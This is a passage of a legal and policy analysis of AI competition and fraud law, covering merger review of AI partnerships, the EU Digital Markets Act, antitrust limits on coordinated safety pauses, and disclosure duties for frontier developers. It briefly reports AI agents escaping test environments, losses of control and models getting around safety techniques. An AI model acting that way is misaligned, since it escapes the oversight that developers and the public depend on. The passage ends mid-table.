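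Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different markets. Goldstein and Salib write only about the market for models, and they agree that the chip and cloud markets look substantially more concentrated. Developers can compete fiercely while all depending on the same few suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had invented the technique behind modern language models, but they did so with billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google itself.

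### Partnerships that fall outside merger law

Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight deals between AI developers or suppliers and large technology companies that authorities in Britain, Germany, Brazil and the European Union have reviewed since late 2023. In nearly every case, the authorities decided that merger law did not apply.

Merger law generally asks whether a deal gives one company control over another. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also act when a company gains "material influence", which is less than control. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied all its computing power and held an exclusive licence to its technology, and the CMA found a high degree of material influence. But Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, so the CMA could review the partnership as a new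 merger only if Microsoft had since gained control. In 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had not. OpenAI had found other investors, and Microsoft had exchanged its exclusive right to supply computing power for a right of first refusal, which gave it only the first chance at new work.

In October 2025, Microsoft gave up that right as well and disclosed a stake of about 27% in OpenAI. Vaithyanathan argues that OpenAI was still dependent, but in a different form. That seems too strong, because a developer that can buy computing power from anyone is in a much better position than one that can't. However, the stake still gives Microsoft a reason to care how OpenAI competes with Microsoft's own AI products.

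The authorities did not always agree. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI, including Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The UK's CMA treated this as a merger and cleared it after considering its effect on competition. The EU closed its procedure, while Brazil's authority ordered a review because it considered the deal much like an ordinary acquisition.

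American law has fewer gaps on partial ownership. The Clayton Act can apply to the purchase of any part of a company's shares, unless the buyer is only a passive investor. In 1957, the Supreme Court held that the chemical company du Pont had violated the act by owning 23% of General Motors, because the shares helped du Pont sell paint and fabrics to the carmaker. A cloud company that owns part of a developer and sells it computing power is in a similar position, although the government would still have to prove that the stake threatened competition. In early 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about their AI partnerships, but for a study, not a lawsuit.

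Legislators elsewhere could lower the threshold for review. But as Vaithyanathan acknowledges, a test broad enough to cover scattered influence would also cover ordinary investments. If the test deterred large investors, there might be fewer independent developers to protect.

### The cases open in 2026

Vaithyanathan also describes cases about how companies behave. Several are against Meta, which changed WhatsApp's terms in ways that kept rival chatbots off the service or made them pay. Authorities in Brazil, Italy and Türkiye ordered Meta to suspend the terms or let rivals in. In June 2026, the European Commission found that the fees amounted to a ban and ordered Meta to restore free access while the Commission's own case continues. These temporary orders show that antitrust enforcement doesn't have to come years late, despite its reputation for doing so.

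The European Commission is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI without paying for them while denying rivals the same access. Brazil has a similar investigation into Google's news summaries.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is accused of abusing a dominant position in any of these cases. Both companies could benefit from the cases, since chatbot developers want to reach people on WhatsApp.

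The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but apparently under consumer law rather than antitrust law. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises press reports that the agency is looking into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) reports that the news came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. The president may now have more influence over how hard the FTC presses such cases. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has left the agency as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

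### The Digital Markets Act

Narechania and Sitaraman think rules set in advance would work better than antitrust lawsuits, because companies build up economic and political power while officials wait. Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now. Some market power can encourage invention by letting a company profit from a new product for a while, and they think AI may be close to the best balance, with about four leaders and many followers.

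The European Union chose ex ante rules for the largest digital platforms. Under its Digital Markets Act, the Commission does not have to define a market or prove that a particular practice harmed competition. It designates certain companies as "gatekeepers", which then owe a fixed list of duties. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, explains how designation normally works:

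1. The company offers one of the services that the act lists, such as cloud computing.
2. It has had annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year.
3. The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and has kept up those numbers for three years.
4. The company notifies the Commission within two months, and the Commission has 45 working days to designate it.

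Gatekeepers must, among other things, let users take their data elsewhere and switch between software services. The Commission can fine gatekeepers that don't comply up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

On 8 December 2026, the Commission designated its first cloud services, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Neither had met the numerical thresholds, partly because cloud companies sell mostly to businesses and the people who use their services are hard to count. The Commission therefore used a slower procedure that lets it consider how dependent customers are. It found that proprietary technology made switching difficult and that heavy investment in AI was strengthening both companies' positions.

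Customers can be stuck with a supplier even in a market that the American index does not count as highly concentrated. The index adds up the squares of companies' market shares, and a total above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. Kirkwood gives worldwide cloud market shares of about 28% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google. Their squares add up to 1,421, and the smaller companies would probably not bring the total to 1,800.

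Vaithyanathan mentions proposals to add foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, to the act's list of services. A customer such as a hospital could then take its records and custom settings to another developer. Another duty might stop developers from favouring some business customers over others. Vipra and Korinek cite OpenAI, which gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4. They also warn against copying platform rules in full, because a platform connects buyers with sellers, while a model does the work itself.

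Legislators could also use designation for safety rules, but they would have to measure something other than customers or sales. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were experimental and had no customers, and a new company could train a dangerous model before it had sold anything. Computing power, research spending or performance in safety tests would be better measures. The European procedure would still be useful, because it requires companies to notify officials when they pass a published threshold and lets officials designate a company that falls below it. The Commission took more than a year with Amazon and Microsoft. Officials would have to move faster with AI developers, because a trailing developer can catch up with the world's best model in that time.

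### Safety and political power

Suppose antitrust law succeeds completely and ten developers compete on price and quality. One of them sells a cheap model that is very good at breaking into hospital computers. Neither its customers nor its rivals have a complaint, so the sale doesn't violate antitrust law, and competition has lowered the model's price. Vipra and Korinek point out that when a product hurts outsiders, a monopolist can reduce the damage by charging more and selling less.

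Antitrust law also does little to limit political power. For decades, American courts have judged most antitrust cases by the effect on customers, mainly through prices, output, quality and innovation. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6% of the world economy, but competition keeps their profits to around 1% of revenue, so customers get a good deal. But governments, hospitals and armies might be unable to function without these companies, and each company could decide what its models would refuse to do for a government. Narechania and Sitaraman want competition policy to take account of such influence over politics and public information. Before a court could act, however, it would have to find an antitrust violation, and in this scenario there may not be one.

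More competition could make AI less safe. Vipra and Korinek argue that developers under pressure from rivals may cut back on safety research and release dangerous models sooner, and that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. If competition became reckless enough, they would prefer a monopoly by a responsible developer. But they add that a monopolist could spend its profits on developing dangerous abilities faster and on lobbying against safety rules. They conclude that governments should both keep the market open to newcomers and impose strict safety standards. Stucke and Ezrachi, who favour stronger antitrust enforcement, also warn that companies are already racing to release flawed models.

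If Goldstein and Salib are right about how quickly followers catch up, concern should shift from monopoly towards a race between developers. A leader only a few months ahead has little time for testing, and any dangerous abilities its model has may soon appear in models that anyone can download. A developer that slows down alone will probably lose customers to its rivals. If it persuades them to slow down too, they may all be breaking the law against agreements that restrict competition.

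## May competing AI developers agree to slow down for safety?

If the leading AI developers all agreed to spend three extra months testing their models, each could slow down without losing customers to the others. But the deal could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and has no exception for good motives.

### How courts judge agreements between rivals

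Almost any contract restrains trade a little. A bakery that agrees to buy all its flour from one mill can't buy from another. Courts therefore read section 1 of the Sherman Act as a ban on unreasonable restraints, and they use two main tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal automatically, or "per se". The competitors lose once the other side proves the agreement, and judges won't hear evidence that it did some good. The Justice Department can also prosecute these agreements as crimes.

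Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The argument usually has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could have made alone.
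3. The plaintiff shows that a milder agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Plaintiffs usually fail at the first step, so companies badly want the rule of reason to apply.

Developers also risk large damages, because a customer who wins an antitrust case normally receives three times the loss (treble damages). Suppose an illegal slowdown makes chatbot subscriptions worth $2 a month less to 10 million people for six months. The subscribers lose $120 million and can collect $360 million. They can collect all of it from one company, which can't then make the others pay a share. A company's lawyers may therefore turn down a joint project even if they expect to win in court.

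### The engineers who said that competition was dangerous

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price. Clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that bidding would push engineers into cheap, careless designs and so endanger the public.

In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that defendants can argue under the rule of reason that their agreement promotes competition, but not that competition itself is bad for the public. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, so anyone who wants one has to ask Congress.

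Under this decision, developers could not defend a slowdown by arguing that competition makes them release models too early, although that is the main reason for slowing down. They could still argue that joint testing gives customers a better product, or that a common standard helps hospitals compare models. But the court would look for benefits to competition among AI developers, and much of the benefit of a delay would go to third parties, such as a clinic that avoids being hacked.

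### Incident reports, joint tests, standards and delays

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers how courts might treat different kinds of safety work. Courts would probably allow most of it, because they would apply the rule of reason and find little harm to competition.

Competing developers might, for example, agree to share incident reports. If one developer's agents escape from a test environment, its rivals can then check their own environments for the same weakness. But a report that also mentions the model's release date or planned price could help the companies coordinate their sales, so a careful agreement would leave those details out.

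In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead would like such testing to include unreleased models, since tests of released models come too late to stop a bad release. But access to an unreleased model may let a rival infer the developer's commercial plans. The companies could reduce this risk by giving access only to a separate testing team.

Courts would normally judge a common safety standard under the rule of reason too. But companies can abuse a standard to keep out a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own recruits, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of the association's model code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to this conduct. A smaller AI developer might bring a similar case over a standard that only the four richest developers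 could afford to meet.

An agreement to delay a release or a training run is much riskier because it limits output. Felstead discusses a scheme from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), in which a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities causes its developer, and then other developers, to pause work on similar models until they have made it safe. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange this:

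- **Voluntary pauses.** Each developer makes its own decision, perhaps under public pressure. The risk is low because there is no agreement.
- **A contract to pause.** The developers make promises to each other. A court could well find this illegal per se.
- **A shared auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. This could still count as a joint limit on output, but the auditor's independence and fixed tests give the developers an argument for the rule of reason.
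- **A legal requirement.** Developers who pause because the law requires it don't violate antitrust law.

Courts sometimes decline to treat an unfamiliar kind of agreement as automatically illegal, and they might do the same for an agreement to pause AI development. The developers would then have to justify the pause under the rule of reason, but under *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* they could not use their best argument, that competition makes AI development less safe.

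A promise in OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI can stop competing without the rival's agreement, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the help, and Felstead thinks the resulting deal might violate section 1.

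Judges have reason to distrust joint slowdowns. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both alleged agreements delayed a technology that would have protected the public. AI developers could do the same by agreeing on a weak safety standard and promising not to exceed it.

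### From an open letter to a class action

In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

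On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which makes the Grok chatbot) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, but Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that a day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

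Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want treble damages and an injunction on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and that they accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption.

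The complaint relies only on public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. It also cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. A cautious company that asks the government whether a plan is legal may therefore be creating evidence for a future plaintiff.

The plaintiffs still have a difficult case. Four executives can all believe that the industry should slow down without promising each other anything, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors doesn't by itself suggest a conspiracy. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes joint work, but that work might have been safety research that delayed nothing. The subscribers would also have to estimate how good their chatbots would have been without the alleged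 agreement. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

Federal officials gave the companies little encouragement. President Trump rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and permission to agree on limits. By October the administration was calling the campaign for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei set out a plan for legislation in November, but it belongs with the proposals to supervise developers as governments supervise banks.

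### The exemption bills

Members of Congress had started work on an antitrust exemption before the September essay. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) dates from 18 June. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, S. 5105). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

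The two texts share much of their wording but differ on delay and on the government's power to intervene.

| | Schiff–Banks bill | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Protects sharing information and help about AI risks? | Yes | Yes |
| Protects delay? | Yes, including agreements to delay | Protects only sharing information and help to coordinate a delay |
| Who must receive notice before a delay? | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division | The Attorney General and the FTC |
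| Who has to prove that the exemption applies? | The companies | The companies |
| When can the exemption fail? | The companies can't prove their purpose, or (for injunctions only) the Attorney General shows that their actions will probably increase AI risks overall | The companies can't prove their purpose, or the Attorney General or FTC finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive conduct |

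Both cover six kinds of risk: theft or hostile use of AI by certain foreign countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, AI that improves itself in a dangerous way, and unauthorised access. So neither would protect developers who wanted to hold back a chatbot because it was bad for children.

Suppose four developers find that their next models can break into hospital computers, and they agree to wait three months. Under the U.S. Senate bill, they would first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the delay. They wouldn't need its approval or have to wait for an answer. If a subscriber then sued, the companies would have to show it was more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows only an insubstantial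 part of the action to have another purpose. A company could therefore lose the exemption if one of its executives had written an email welcoming the delay as a chance to catch up with a rival.

Latta's wording leaves more doubt about whether those four developers would be protected. It protects the information and help they exchange while planning the delay, but doesn't expressly protect a promise to delay. A judge might decide that protecting the planning would be pointless without protecting the promise, but a company's lawyer would hesitate to rely on that.

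Both texts exclude price-fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts and the exchange of price and cost information from protection, but these exclusions apply only to the clause on sharing information and help, not to the clause on delay. If one developer agreed to hold back its medical model while another held back its legal one, each might end up with a market to itself. The companies would still have to prove that safety was their only real purpose, but it would be simpler to apply the exclusions to delays as well.

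A company that receives information must have reasonable controls against using it for other purposes. Customers can still sue over anything outside the exemption, but they may not know what to sue over, because both texts keep the notices secret.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Attorney General can seek an injunction, but once the companies have proved their purpose, the Attorney General must show that the agreement would probably increase AI risks overall. A sincere but needlessly long delay would be hard to stop, since the bill sets no maximum length. The U.S. House of Representatives amendment, by contrast, makes the exemption too easy to remove. Officials can remove it by finding that a company is acting unreasonably, so a new administration could expose companies to lawsuits over an agreement its predecessor had tolerated.

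Neither text would bind foreign authorities. European law expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development, unless they bring enough benefits and give consumers a fair share of those benefits.

### Older safe harbours

A safe harbour protects conduct that meets stated conditions. In 1984, Congress created one for joint research, fearing that antitrust suits were holding American technology back, and in 1993 it extended the law to joint production. Courts must apply the rule of reason to these ventures. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they are liable only for the actual loss, so the $360 million in the earlier example would fall to $120 million.

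Felstead thinks the joint research law already covers some safety testing, but not pauses, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review, conditions that the Schiff–Banks bill does not impose.

Cybersecurity law is a more generous precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from sharing information about hacking threats. Companies remained nervous, so in 2015 Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law. Both AI texts adapt the 2015 law. It is a good precedent for their sharing clause because it protects warnings and technical help, but a poor one for their delay clause because it doesn't protect agreements to keep products off the market.

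The Defense Production Act comes closer to allowing a pause. Section 708 lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An administration could try using it for AI without a new statute, but the current administration opposes a coordinated slowdown.

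Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials study a proposed project and reply that they don't intend to sue, that they will sue or that they won't say. The reply describes only their present intentions and doesn't stop anyone else from suing. A review often takes months. But in 2020 federal antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days, and they could make the same promise for urgent AI risks.

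The general guidelines that the agencies issued in 2000 also helped, until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. In them, the agencies had promised not to challenge most collaborations between companies with 20% of the market or less, or research projects with at least three independent competitors. Felstead thinks such limits wouldn't suit frontier developers, which are few and large, but wants the agencies to write new guidelines that cover AI safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

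State governments could also allow coordinated pauses, because antitrust law doesn't forbid conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. California, for example, could in principle set up and oversee a scheme for such pauses. Developers would get no protection if the state simply approved whatever they had agreed.

### Exemption, guidance or neither?

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the case for the Schiff–Banks bill. Its writers helped the sponsors with the text through the Law Reform Institute. They argue that company lawyers can't approve urgent conversations between researchers when the law is so unclear, and that formal contracts and business reviews are too slow.

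Their main example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. American companies say Chinese developers have done this on a large scale by getting access to the American companies' models under false pretences. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that because of antitrust concerns, its members had discussed cautiously how to identify distillation, but not how to counter it. Members could exchange details of suspicious accounts under the bill's sharing clause. But if they agreed to refuse the same customers, a court might call that a boycott, which the sharing clause doesn't protect. They might then have to notify the government and rely on the delay clause, which also covers limits on use.

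Just Security also points out that companies may want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release, but fear falling behind competitors if they do so alone. An opponent could reply that the government should then require all developers to allow a longer review, which would also bind those who refused to join a private agreement.

It is hard to tell how much safety work antitrust law prevents. Much of the evidence comes from companies that would benefit from an antitrust exemption, and they have other reasons not to help their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an exemption. Still, lawyers don't usually publicize the projects they reject, so the lack of public examples doesn't prove that the problem is small.

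Most of the antitrust experts polled in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to an exemption. The poll didn't measure opinion across the profession, but the experts gave detailed reasons. One recalled industries that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repair a bad statute, and cited the engineers' case as a reason not to let officials trade competition for safety.

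The best reply is that guidance can't stop private lawsuits like *Buist*, which subscribers brought. How much this matters depends on the agreement. An incident report that omits prices and release dates is probably legal already, so a clear statement from the agencies might be enough to reassure nervous lawyers. Guidance isn't enough for a promise to delay a model, because the agencies can't overrule the Supreme Court. Developers who want legal protection for that promise need a statute or some form of government supervision.

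*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. One of the Chamber's experts rejected an exemption because developers have shown that they won't reliably put safety first. The expert wanted rules set in advance instead, which would avoid the antitrust problem. Opponents of this approach can reply that Congress may not pass such rules in time.

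A private slowdown might also fail even if no court blocked it. Just Security cites the Frontier Model Forum's estimate that foreign developers match American models after four to six months. If the leading American developers waited for a year, customers could switch to a foreign model made without the extra safety work. That limits how much the leading developers could exploit their customers, but also how much a delay could improve safety. A pause of a few weeks to fix a known weakness seems more realistic than a long one, and would be easier for a court or an agency to check.

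Even then, officials could judge the delay only if the developers told the truth about the weakness. Under both texts, the developers would describe the danger themselves, in a secret notice about models that few outsiders had seen.

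## Can fraud law make developers tell the truth about risk?

Fraud law protects honest sellers as well as buyers. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain why. His reasoning also applies to hospitals that buy AI models but can't tell which are well tested.

Suppose half the models on sale are well tested. Each is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs its developer $80,000 to supply. The other half are badly tested, and each is worth $40,000 and costs $20,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70,000. At that price the careful developers lose $10,000 on every sale, so they leave the market or stop testing. Hospitals then realize that only badly tested models remain and won't pay more than $40,000.

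If q is the share of well-tested models, hospitals will pay up to

100,000 × q + 40,000 × (1 − q)

This reaches the $80,000 that careful developers need only if at least two-thirds of the models are well tested.

Careful developers can solve the problem by telling hospitals which tests they ran, but only if developers can't profit from lying about tests. A developer that sells a bad model as a good one can charge $60,000 more for it. If courts catch one such lie in four, the penalty must exceed $240,000 per sale to make lying unprofitable.

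### What a victim of fraud has to prove

The details vary between American states, but someone who sues for fraud at common law, the law that judges have built up case by case, generally has to prove five things:

1. The defendant made a false statement of fact.
2. The statement was material to a reasonable person's decision.
3. The defendant knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true.
4. The victim reasonably relied on it.
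5. The victim lost money as a result.

Suppose a developer tells a hospital that its model passed a test for leaking patient records, when the model had failed. If the hospital buys the model and records leak, the hospital can win a fraud suit, provided it can get the test results. If the same model hacks a clinic, the clinic has no fraud claim, because it never relied on anything the developer said. A developer that ran a poor test and sincerely believed the result hasn't committed fraud.

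Two federal rules relax these requirements. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and the FTC only has to show that a material claim was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. However, a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away the FTC's main way of getting refunds for victims, and the agency usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. It first has to get an order against the company, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

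Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers statements connected with buying or selling shares and other securities. It bans false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. The SEC must prove that the speaker knew or recklessly ignored the truth, but not that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. Investors who sue must also prove reliance and loss. But for widely traded shares, courts presume that investors relied on the market price and that public lies affected it. So once a developer's shares trade publicly, a false claim in a technical report could make the developer liable to shareholders who never read the report.

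### Safety frameworks and test reports

A developer's safety framework sets out how it will recognise dangerous abilities in a model and what safeguards it will then use. Much of this concerns the future, and breaking a promise is fraud only if the developer never meant to keep it. Judges also dismiss fraud claims based on vague self-praise, such as "We put safety first", which lawyers call puffery. "We monitor every test session", however, is a statement of fact that a court can check against the logs.

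Test reports are the easiest to police because they consist mostly of factual claims. If a developer reports that its model refused 98% of requests for help with biological weapons, that is either true or false. If the developer leaves out a second test, in which the model helped half the time when people disguised the request, it may have told a half-truth. But if it publishes nothing about biological weapons, it has probably not violated Rule 10b-5, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the rule's ban on misleading statements doesn't cover pure silence.

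The difference between silence and a half-truth may matter in California's case against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Whether the public disclosures misled anyone depends largely on whether OpenAI implied that the 27 were the only ones.

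The law protects opinions more than statements of fact. Suppose a developer writes, "We believe this model is safe to release." Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision on share offerings, this can be misleading if the developer doesn't believe it, or if the developer leaves out facts, such as unfinished testing, that undermine the basis a reader would assume it had for that belief. The statement isn't misleading just because the model later turns out to be dangerous.

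### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public share offering on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) picks out more specific warnings. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could damage that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how closely their goals match its own. The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

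Anthropic has good legal reasons to be thorough. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses caused by a material falsehood or omission in the offering documents, even if the company made an honest mistake. A 1995 law protects companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but it doesn't apply to initial public offerings, although judges give some similar protection. A company seldom gets sued for warning too much, so prospectuses tend to bury serious risks among routine ones.

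A long list of warnings can also leave readers unsure how worried the company is. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A reader can't tell from the word "could" whether the company means 25% or one in a million. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. A lawsuit over this would be hard to win, because Amodei's estimate is an opinion and he has already made it public.

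Courts are stricter about events that have already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing misuse of user data as a possibility when a political consultancy had already misused it. A developer whose agents have escaped from a test should therefore say so, and not just warn that they might.

The bigger limitation is that securities law protects investors rather than the public. Courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its size. A 2% chance of an accident that would cost a developer $50 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, which most investors would want to know about. But suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion and the accident would do $5 trillion of damage. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so at least four-fifths of the damage would fall on other people. Chakravorti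 (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic writes little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

### What false AI claims have cost

Most American enforcement over AI claims has involved small companies that exaggerated what their products could do.

| Year | Company | Alleged falsehood | Result |
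|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Delphia and Global Predictions, investment advisers | They overstated their use of AI | Paid the SEC $400,000 between them |
| 2024 | DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | Agreed to pay $193,000 in an FTC case |
| 2024 | Evolv | Its AI scanners reliably found weapons | Had to let some schools cancel contracts |
| 2024 | Pieces Technologies | Its hospital software made severe errors less than once in 100,000 times | Settled with Texas without a fine |
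| 2025 | accessiBe | Its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people | Agreed to pay the FTC $1 million |
| 2025 | Presto Automation | Its AI took restaurant orders without human help | SEC order without a fine |
| 2025 | Founder of Nate, a shopping app | AI completed purchases that workers in fact made by hand | Criminal and SEC charges, after raising over $42 million |

None of these cases concerned a frontier developer or a catastrophic risk. The Pieces case is the closest to a dispute over a model's test report, because Texas challenged a published error rate. Outside AI, Boeing paid the SEC $200 million in 2022 over assurances that its 737 MAX was safe, which it had made after one of the planes crashed. The case shows that securities law can apply to a very large company's safety claims, but the SEC acted more than three years after a second crash had brought the death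 toll to 346.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, could face billions of dollars in damages or penalties, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). By the time California sued in November, at least eight other states had cases against OpenAI, mostly over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied to California that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that it has published detailed reports on the problem.

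California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $67,500 if the court counted 27 misleading statements, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million Californian readers. In 2022 a California appeal court approved penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

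Federal enforcement depends more on the administration. In 2024 the FTC banned the company Rytr from selling an AI tool that wrote customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, citing the president's AI policy.

### California turns fraud law into a disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bans false statements and, unlike ordinary fraud law, also imposes a duty to speak. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with over $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have more duties.

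A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its tests for catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from its own use of its models, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or other crimes, or loss of control.

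No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks either. Compared with older fraud law, the state has much less to prove:

| | Common-law fraud | FTC's deception ban | Rule 10b-5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
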